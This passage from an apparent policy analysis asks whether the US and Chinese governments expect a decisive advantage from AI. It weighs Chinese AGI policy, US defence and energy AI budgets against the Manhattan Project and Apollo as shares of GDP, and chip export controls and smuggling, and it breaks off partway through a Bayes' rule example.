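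The 2019 white paper was much less confident than Chen. It admitted that the armed forces had not finished mechanising and warned of "technology surprise" and a growing gap between generations of weapons. That sounds at least as much like fear of an American advantage as hope for a Chinese one. In China as elsewhere, officers who write about the future of war are also usually asking for money to prepare for it, so the boldest articles are weak evidence of what Xi believes.

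### Is China racing to AGI?

An army can fight an intelligentized war without AGI. Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are also trying to build AGI, and part of the disagreement is about the term 通用人工智能 in the 15th Five-Year Plan. The planners promise to explore "pathways towards general AI", and Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document.

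The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers that translation because she thinks the term describes how many things a system can be used for, while American definitions of AGI usually compare the system's intelligence with a person's. She also noticed that the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, left the term out. Officials apparently see AGI as something for researchers to explore over several years. A participant in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the term has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan counts for more, because it usually affects which officials win promotion. Still, the five-year plan gives AGI only half a sentence, and planners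 would surely have given it more if they thought it would settle their contest with the United States.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal (Chan, 2026). He said they want AI to improve many industries and services, and that they and most of the country's AI companies are competing instead to make models cheaper to run, get more people using them and put them into robots and cars. American Affairs likewise describes the comparison of AI to electricity as perhaps the most influential Chinese view of the technology.

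Chan also told the committee that if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, the United States would hold "the decisive advantage". He meant only that it would win the race, but the remark suggests another explanation for China's modest aims. Chinese leaders may want to race but be unable to get enough chips. Chan thinks both shortages and official priorities shape China's behaviour, which makes it hard to interpret. Russia posed the same problem, but China is much closer to the frontier of AI, so shortages are a weaker explanation for its lack of a crash programme to build AGI. Chan says China does have a "Manhattan Project-like program", but its purpose is to make the country largely self-sufficient in chips. A government would do this if it mainly feared being cut off, but it would also have to do so if it planned to race for AGI later.

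The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was less sure than Chan. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) uses four interpretations of what is happening in China to assess whether, and how far, the country is pursuing AGI. It concludes that China's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be. A mixed answer is more useful than a yes or no because ministries, provinces, companies and the army may want different things. CNAS also advised the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China built it first, which would make little sense if the country that came second could never catch up.

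Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they limit this judgement to how China talks and behaves in public, and they think its leaders might feel compelled to join a race if convinced that one was under way.

The strongest opposing argument came from the Jamestown Foundation in 2025, which argued that China is pursuing AGI and wide use of AI as two halves of one strategy. In its account, frontier research gives China the most capable systems under its own control, while everyday use makes money and keeps the public on the party's side. If so, a plan that focuses on using AI in factories and hospitals does not show that China is indifferent to AGI.

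Much of the evidence comes from below the national level. In 2020, Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of a person. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The city followed in 2023 with measures to explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had its own three-year plan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai began an AGI programme in April 2025. That September, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

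According to CSET's *China's Embodied AI*, a review of Chinese scientific papers supports China's public claim to be working toward AGI. Some Chinese researchers doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. They expect more from "embodied" AI, in which machines such as robots and self-driving cars improve by acting in the physical world. If they are right, China could be racing toward AGI without building data centres on the American scale, and analysts who looked only at computing power would miss it.

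Chinese leaders would also have good reason to hide a race, because announcing one would invite tighter controls on the chips they need. There is a precedent in China's nuclear program, where Mao Zedong's public remarks were a poor guide to his intentions. He called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but in January 1955 he and his colleagues secretly decided to build one. China tested it in 1964.

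Jamestown's evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Much of it is ordinary industrial policy under a fashionable name. The city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition that drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui offered subsidies to winning projects that settled in the province. Jamestown also counts an order to put general-purpose language models into factories as a step toward AGI, and concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech. A secret programme would need the same scarce chips and many of the same engineers as the companies that keep publishing their models and methods, whereas in 1955 no Chinese company was publishing nuclear bomb designs. A large hidden effort seems unlikely, although outsiders could easily miss a small one, or a decision to start one later.

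China could be trying to build AGI without its leaders expecting a decisive advantage from it. Jamestown describes more limited benefits from success, which would close the gap with American companies, bring AGI models under the party's control and serve as "a lever of international power".

### What the middle powers want

Governments with no realistic chance of leading in AI mostly want to avoid depending on the countries that lead. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote Britain's AI action plan of January 2025, wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with some companies of its own at the frontier. Emmanuel Macron has treated AI as a matter of French and European sovereignty since 2018 and has championed the French company Mistral as an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 aimed to make the European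 Union a global leader in AI, but it proposed shared computing centres, better access to data and wider use by European firms. These measures would make Europe more self-reliant without giving it power over anyone else. India's 2018 strategy had the slogan "AI for All", and the government has since subsidised computing for start-ups and supported models that work in Indian languages.

None of these governments is seeking dominance, and their strategies make sense only if no other state is about to achieve it. Home-grown models, like Russia's, protect a country against being cut off from foreign ones, but they would offer almost no protection against a state with a decisive advantage. Perhaps these governments have considered that danger and decided that they can do nothing about it. More probably, they expect AI to be important and to give the leading states an advantage, but not a decisive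 one.

The United Arab Emirates has taken a different approach to dependence. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and wants to be among the world's leaders in the field by 2031, largely to have a source of income after oil. To get there quickly, it has relied on American chips and partners, including OpenAI, which announced plans in 2025 for a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates will depend on Washington for as long as it needs those chips, and its rulers seem to think a position near the front of AI development is worth that dependence.

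## Does government spending match the rhetoric?

American leaders talk about AI as a race, but until 2026 their government spent little on it compared with American companies. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion to build government-owned AI infrastructure, as part of a $1.45 trillion defence budget. Congress had not agreed by late November. Quick approval would have been good evidence that Washington expected something extraordinary from AI.

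### The Pentagon's request

For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones. Its request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is far larger. The Department of War's (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) contains a $102.5 billion section on new technology and autonomy. This consists of $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, $46 billion for AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a classified programme called "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and $0.5 billion for projects under Hegseth's AI strategy.

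The drone money attracted the most attention. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of the group in charge of it would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme. But little of this is for AI. Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", and most of the rest would buy unmanned vehicles, supply them, and protect more than 250 sites from enemy drones.

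The $46 billion is better evidence of what the administration expects from AI. Officials want to replace scattered clusters of chips with a planned network of computing centres, some overseas beside regional military commands. They plan to spend $29.5 billion on one part of the effort, the AI Arsenal, which would put supercomputers in hardened buildings cleared for secret intelligence work. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official says it will help "build the strategic advantage we need".

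That advantage would still be limited. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $35 billion to $60 billion with its chips, so $46 billion would pay for roughly one, and the largest technology companies are each building more than that. The government could run AI models securely and train some of its own, but it could not build as much computing capacity as its suppliers. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), which contains the $46 billion, also includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals and $71.4 billion for nuclear forces. Officials who expected AI to decide the contest between states would probably have requested more for it relative to these other items.

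### What Congress is willing to pay

The administration put almost all of this money in a separate $350 billion package, which it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Only $1 billion of the drone group's $54.6 billion was in the ordinary budget, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains. The ordinary budget also included none of the $4.2 billion for buying AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The administration did the same with most of the money for missile defence, which Trump has championed, so this choice doesn't necessarily mean that AI was a low priority.

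Congress was unenthusiastic. In June, House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and gave the drone group $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In July, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026) reported that the House's alternative contained $73 billion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together, less than the administration wanted for drones and AI alone. The same month, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) contrasted the funding with two sweeping directives on AI that the White House had issued within two weeks of each other.

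Senate appropriators were more generous in November, and moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists munitions, F-35 fighters, missile defence and an extra $3 billion for the drone group among its highlights. These items seem to account for most of the $69 billion, so the rest could fund only a small part of the AI infrastructure.

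The rest depends on the reconciliation bill. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill "is not going to happen", but that one with about $100 billion for defence might (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*). Trump told the Senate to pass the full amount "IMMEDIATELY". John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, called its prospects an "open question", with only weeks left before Democrats took control of the chamber. He summarised supporters' case for the bill as "we're running out of everything" (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). That argument concerns depleted stocks, in a year when the United States had been at war with Iran, and has little to do with winning an AI race.

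The president's request suggests that the administration expects a large advantage from AI. But Congress has treated the AI money as one more item that can wait, while a stopgap law keeps the government running until 11 December.

### The Genesis Mission's budget

The Genesis Mission, which its supporters compared to the Manhattan Project, has cost much less. By mid-2026 the Department of Energy had awarded $320 million under it and invited research teams to compete for about $294 million more. Most of that came from the department's regular budget, including money for work already under way, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

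The Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers for fiscal 2027, FedScoop reported. Its *DOE FY 2027 Budget Brief* promised a "golden age of scientific discovery." Yet the department proposed cutting its Office of Science, which funds much of the mission, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. House appropriators proposed $8.53 billion instead, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

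The awards understate the mission's size because national laboratories also contribute existing staff and computers. Protecting AI while cutting other research suggests that officials do favour it, but prioritising it within a shrinking science budget is far from a crash programme.

### China's public money

China's totals are harder to find, because ministries, provinces, cities and state-owned companies all pay for AI, and investment funds announce capital they will spend over many years. The third phase of the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. Its term is fifteen years, so if it spent the money evenly, it would spend around $3 billion a year. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The Big Fund is one of its backers, so adding the two counts some of the money twice.

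Bank of America estimated in 2025 that capital spending on AI in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with about 400 billion yuan, or $56 billion, coming from the government. China's output was about 140 trillion yuan, so the public share would be

400 billion ÷ 140 trillion = 0.0029, or about 0.3% of GDP.

If the estimate is roughly right, China's government spends considerably more on AI than the American government, both in dollars and as a share of the economy. But a bank made the estimate to advise investors, and it is unclear how much of the money would have gone into ordinary data centres and telecom networks anyway. The spending also fits the "AI Plus" policy, since putting AI into every factory and hospital takes a great deal of computing.

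Military spending is even less certain. China publishes a defence budget, 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, but no figure for AI. CSET made the best-known estimate in 2021, using purchasing records that the Chinese armed forces had published in 2020. It found 343 contracts for AI equipment and inferred that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as it estimated the Pentagon was spending. The records left out secret purchases, and the estimate depends on what counts as AI. It also predates the current generation of models, so spending could now be several times higher.

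### Private investment

Companies spend much more than either government. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Most of it is for data centres and their equipment, but the total also includes Amazon's warehouses and some buildings abroad.

Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion into those in China, a ratio of nearly twelve to one, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. Some of the American money later pays for computing in the four firms' data centres, so the American total overlaps with the figures for those firms. The Chinese total omits a lot of state-backed investment, because state-backed funds do much of the investing there that private funds do in America.

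None of this investment shows what a government believes. Investors buy a share of a data centre because they expect customers to pay for its services. They would do so even if AI made every country richer without giving any of them an advantage over the others. They may also disagree with their government about who those customers should be. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) explains that AI companies choose between selling to businesses, consumers and governments, or using AI themselves, and that the most profitable choice may not serve national security.

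High private spending could even be a mistake. Investors increasingly doubt that spending on frontier models will bring the returns companies have promised, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House.

### A comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Politicians who want a crash programme usually cite the Manhattan Project, and the US-China commission did so when it recommended such a programme for AGI. Because dollar amounts from the 1940s mean little now, a better comparison is each programme's cost in its most expensive year as a share of that year's GDP.

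The Manhattan Project cost about $0.94 billion in fiscal 1944, when American GDP was about $224 billion:

0.94 ÷ 224 = 0.0042, or 0.42%.

Apollo, the programme that put people on the Moon, cost about $2.97 billion in fiscal 1966, when GDP was about $813 billion:

2.97 ÷ 813 = 0.0037, or 0.37%.

There is no official total for present federal spending on AI. A rough one for fiscal 2026 adds the $13.4 billion sought for autonomous systems, about $2 billion for other military AI and about $3 billion for civilian research, which makes roughly $18 billion. GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, or $32,000 billion:

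18 ÷ 32,000 = 0.0006, or 0.06%.

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon's AI request without the drones is 46 + 2.4 + 0.5 = $48.9 billion. The Department of Energy's supercomputers bring this to $50.1 billion:

50.1 ÷ 32,000 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

Adding all $53.6 billion for drones gives $103.7 billion, or 0.32%. The four companies' capital spending is

725 ÷ 32,000 = 0.023, or 2.3%.

| Spending | Share of US GDP |
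|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, fiscal 1944 | 0.42% |
| Apollo, fiscal 1966 | 0.37% |
| Federal AI and autonomy, fiscal 2026 (rough) | 0.06% |
| AI request, fiscal 2027, without drones | 0.16% |
| AI request, fiscal 2027, with drones | 0.32% |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | 2.3% |

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.42% of US GDP in a single year. The same share of today's $32 trillion economy would be about $134 billion, and the government now spends about a seventh of that on AI. The 2027 request would come close but still fall short, even if Congress approved all of it and all the drones counted as AI. Private companies' AI spending is more than five times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

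Comparing AI spending with the Manhattan Project as a share of GDP leaves out secret programmes, which could be large. It also understates the government's commitment to the Manhattan Project, which took scarce engineers, metals and electricity during a world war. The bomb was expensive because separating uranium and making plutonium were physically difficult. It would have been just as powerful if they had been easier, so a low share of GDP cannot by itself show that a government expects little from AI.

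### Land, power and loans

The American government also helps AI companies in ways that hardly appear in its AI budget. Cowan's *The Soldier's Servant* describes how Biden opened federal land to AI data centres in January 2025, and how Trump replaced that order in July with one that dropped its clean-power conditions and sped up permits. The Army has since offered long leases on nine more bases, according to Soha's *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi*, a Vietnamese article based partly on Business Insider's reporting. The Army rejects any bid for a data centre without a power plant. It hopes to attract private capital and get backup electricity for its bases, so the government seems to want the power at least as much as the AI. Some legislators are wary of such projects, and the House defence bill would require scrutiny of data centres on bases, according to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on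 data centers, minerals loan* (2026).

A small budget item can support a much larger amount of lending. The Pentagon's lending office can already lend up to $200 billion, but it needs money set aside to cover expected losses. The 2027 request includes $20 billion for this, enough to support the full $200 billion if a tenth of it were lost. The loans are meant for defence supply chains and critical technologies in general, so only some would help AI. The government has also begun to buy shares in companies, including about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the Pentagon wants $1 billion for an investment fund that could buy into AI hardware, among many other things.

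This help shows that officials want more data centres and chip factories in the United States soon. It is stronger evidence of what the government expects than private spending is, because it puts public land and money at risk. But governments help shipyards and car factories in much the same way, to support jobs or to depend less on foreign suppliers. A lease or a loan also gives the government no say in who uses the finished data centre, and a state that expected a decisive advantage would surely ask for that say.

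### Weak belief, or a state that lets firms pay?

The government may spend little because it doesn't expect AI to be decisive, or because it does but sees no reason to pay for what companies are already buying. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, came close to the second view in September 2026. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, he calls American companies' "commercial dominance" something "that we want to harness". The Pentagon didn't pay to develop the models on its AI platform, which he said up to two million people a week were using, compared with perhaps 80,000 people using AI before the platform was introduced.

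This explanation is partly convincing, because $46 billion of public spending would add only about 6% to what four companies are already investing and might not improve the country's chances much. But in the earlier example, mastery of the world is worth a hundred years of national output. At that value, the $46 billion would be worth spending even if it raised the chance of winning by only one in 70,000, yet Congress has been slow to provide it.

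Whether a government takes control of AI development is better evidence of what it expects than how much it spends, because companies will not hand over control voluntarily. A government that expected a decisive advantage could let investors pay for the data centres and still nationalise the leading laboratories, or at least decide who may use their best models. It could also bring back the secrecy and vetting of the atomic bomb programme. These measures need not cost much compared with $725 billion. Emergency budgets would also be evidence, especially if Congress passed them within weeks and took the money from popular programmes.

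So far, the government has done little of this. When Anthropic found in April 2026 that its Mythos model could discover dangerous security flaws in software, the company decided not to release it to the public. CNAS notes that the government likewise leaves safeguards against misuse to individual firms. The planned government-owned data centres and the classified "deterrence" programme are small steps towards control, but the data centres would not give Washington any authority over the companies that build the best models. The evidence therefore suggests that the government believes only weakly in a decisive advantage, but fairly strongly in an edge. This is less certain because political and legal obstacles could also explain the inaction. A president who wanted to nationalise a laboratory would face lawsuits, and many of its engineers might leave.

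A crash in AI investment would make it easier to tell which of the two explanations is right, because the government could no longer rely on private money. Bego thinks strategic competition could push governments to prop up the market. If Washington then rescued only the banks and power companies, it would be treating the crash as an ordinary financial crisis. But if it took over the unfinished data centres and kept training larger models at public expense, it would be much harder to argue that its leaders expected AI to give them only an edge.

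## What do export controls on AI chips show about governments' beliefs?

The sales a government restricts, like the purchases it makes, can show what it expects from AI. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which are rules that ban or require a license for sales to named countries or firms, to keep the best AI chips out of China. The controls cost the government little, but American companies lost a large market, and the government has had to ask its allies to give up sales too. It accepted those losses for nearly three years, then began to allow some sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. A government that expected a decisive advantage from AI should have refused to make that exchange.

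### Why chips?

To build an advanced AI model, a company needs data, skilled people, electricity and computing power. The first three are hard to keep from China. Data and published methods cross borders in seconds, and Chinese engineers working abroad can go home. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, points out in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. The chips that supply computing power are easier to withhold because they are physical objects, developers need thousands of them at once, and very few companies can make the best ones.

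The American controls cover AI chips, the tools for making them, and high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Each control would be easy to get round without the others. For example, if Washington blocked only finished chips, China could buy the tools and make its own. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the most advanced tools, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on the risks of AI. The United States added controls on memory in December 2024, in a rule summarised in the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024). China has a serious shortage of this memory. Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026, according to 80,000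 Hours.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind them. Earlier US administrations had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of their rivals in important technologies. Sullivan said that this was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

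Sullivan set no upper limit on the lead he wanted for the United States, so it could include a decisive one, and he came closer to describing a decisive advantage than most American policy documents do. But he did not say that the lead would let the United States dominate other countries. He also placed AI in only one of the three families of technology that he expected to matter most over the next decade. The others were biotechnology and clean energy, and few people expect clean energy to let any country dominate the world.

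Four years later, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and she concluded from their policies that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". Officials who expected a decisive advantage would have good reason to look for a number, because a lead just short of decisive would be worth far less than one just past it. If they expected only an edge, they wouldn't need a number, since each extra month would add a little value. The lack of a clear answer fits an edge better, although it may only mean that nobody has tried to work out the number.

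The first US rules came on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then made slower versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the bureau changed the limits to cover those too. The bureau said both sets of rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Military advantage is a reason to keep chips from any dangerous rival, whether or not AI can be decisive.

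Biden's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, went much further. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and it also covered some *model weights*, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland would have faced limits on how many chips they could buy. A government worried only about the Chinese army would have little reason to limit chip sales to Switzerland, so the rule suggests that Biden's officials cared about where the most capable AI would be built.

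The AI Diffusion Rule is weaker evidence of the Biden administration's beliefs than it looks, because the administration published it five days before leaving office, and its successors would have had to enforce it and handle the complaints. In May 2025, after protests from companies and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

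### From a ban to a share of the revenue

Trump's officials began by tightening the controls on China. In April 2025 they blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the 2023 limits, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. In July they reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. In its AI Action Plan, also published in July, the administration told officials to deny advanced computing power to foreign adversaries.

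In December 2025 Trump cleared the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a policy of reviewing applications case by case. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that China could import no more than half as many of the chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, that buyers could not use them for military purposes, and that the American government would take up to 25% of the revenue. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

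These sales are hard to square with a literal belief in mastery of the world. If mastery is again worth a hundred years of American output, or $3,200 trillion, and Nvidia could sell China $20 billion of H200s in a year (an invented figure), the sales would be worthwhile only if they lowered America's chance of winning by less than

20 billion ÷ 3,200 trillion, or about one in 160,000.

Nobody who thought that computing power decides the race could be that confident that the chips would make no difference.

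The administration's argument that sales would keep China dependent was better than its argument about money. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The administration reasoned that if they kept writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to improve its own, and Washington could still cut off the supply later. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", yet he too pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. His position is consistent only if dependence slows China more than the chips help it.

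Hardly any H200s went to China. Nvidia had sold none by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy them, but Nvidia had still delivered none. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The low figure is weak evidence of American beliefs, because Washington had been willing to let Nvidia sell many more.

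At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". He complained that the department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List, its main list of restricted firms, since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Shepardson and Freifeld add that the department had held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 others while the administration tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

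In his written testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) called the technologies he protects the "crown jewels" of the American economy. He had 299 enforcement positions and $122 million a year to protect them all, with 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. He thought the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the president's request would only raise it to 669 positions and $301 million. The government wants to spend $46 billion on its own AI infrastructure, so an extra $179 million is a small price for keeping chips from its main rival, and the government could have asked for the money years earlier.

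### Smuggled and rented chips

With so few inspectors, the controls have been easy to evade. According to 80,000 Hours, one network replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of a made-up brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Kessler described an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. On 17 November 2026, the US Departments of Commerce and Justice reported seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations under Trump (*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice*, 2026).

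Their statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips for data centres. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it was diverting chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the November statement announced no charges against Huang or the company.

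The allegations are more serious than the official account. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites an earlier claim that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of chips into China, and a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after June 2025. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, and Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. If the Times is right, officials suspected a diversion for more than a year while shipments continued. The Commerce Department can restrict a company without waiting for a conviction, and a government that feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage from AI would surely have stopped the shipments first.

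Clayton, the intelligence director who heads the Super Intelligence Force, was relaxed about chips leaking to China. Asked whether China had obtained advanced chips, he said it appeared so from the facts alleged in an indictment and that Americans should be proud that every country wanted their technology, according to Cybernews' *US intel chief says Americans should be “proud” China gained access*.

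Renting chips in data centres abroad was simpler for Chinese companies than smuggling them. American officials had long treated renting as legal because no goods went to China. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. By 2026 renting had become China's largest source of American computing power, according to 80,000 Hours.

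A new US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

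Officials justified the rule by saying that China might use advanced models to improve its weapons, spy, disrupt computer systems and spread disinformation, among other things. A country could do all of these while in second place, so these reasons again imply that officials expect AI to give an advantage, but not a decisive one. Officials will also decide applications case by case rather than impose a ban. And the rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, so the US government is still willing to let Chinese companies make money with American chips as long as they don't train advanced models on them.

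The rule's origins make it harder to interpret as the belief of a single government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it at all. It also noted the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing power as a service was outside its rules. The bureau now holds that its 2023 rule already prohibited the rentals, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

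The rule also came at an awkward time. Nvidia had announced the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November, after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, American officials disagreed about evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, and the attorney general said that investigators had reached no conclusion. Congress was demanding action, so an administration that cared only about headlines would also have wanted a strict new rule that week.

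### China turns down the chips

Chinese leaders told their companies to hold off on buying H200s in order to protect China's own chip industry. They had done much the same with the H20 in 2025, when regulators summoned Nvidia about possible back doors and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Beijing accepted slower progress so that it would depend less on the United States later, a choice that Lutnick's remark about addiction can only have encouraged. If Chinese leaders had expected AGI to be decisive within a few years, they should have welcomed as many H200s as they could get.

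Beijing's refusal of the H200 was a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. In 2026 they also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which fall just below the American limits, and used them for AI. The November rule will make refusing the H200 a greater sacrifice. If companies lose their rented chips and Beijing still tells them not to buy the H200, that will be much stronger evidence that it values self-sufficiency above speed.

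China has also used export controls. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric cars, missiles and much else. By May 2025 it had restricted exports of rare earths and banned sales of some other minerals to the United States, and carmakers abroad were having to stop production lines. In October 2025 it announced far wider controls, which would have covered goods made in other countries with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce a few weeks later. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already subject to them.

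Washington therefore suspended an export control to get minerals. That makes sense if the controls protect an advantage that a government can weigh against car production. The episode also shows that a country behind in AI can still hurt the leader badly through means that have little to do with AI.

### A worked example

Strict controls are evidence that a government believes strongly in AI, while paid exceptions are evidence against it. *Bayes' rule* can combine the two. An analyst takes how likely each possible belief seemed beforehand and multiplies it by how likely each act would be if the government held that belief. The analyst then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 100%.

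All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the government might believe that AI brings a decisive advantage, believe that it brings an edge, or care mainly about commerce and politics, and that these seem equally likely at first. Strict controls have a probability of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively under the three beliefs. Later paid sales have a probability of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. If the two acts are independent once the belief is fixed, the products are

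decisive: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

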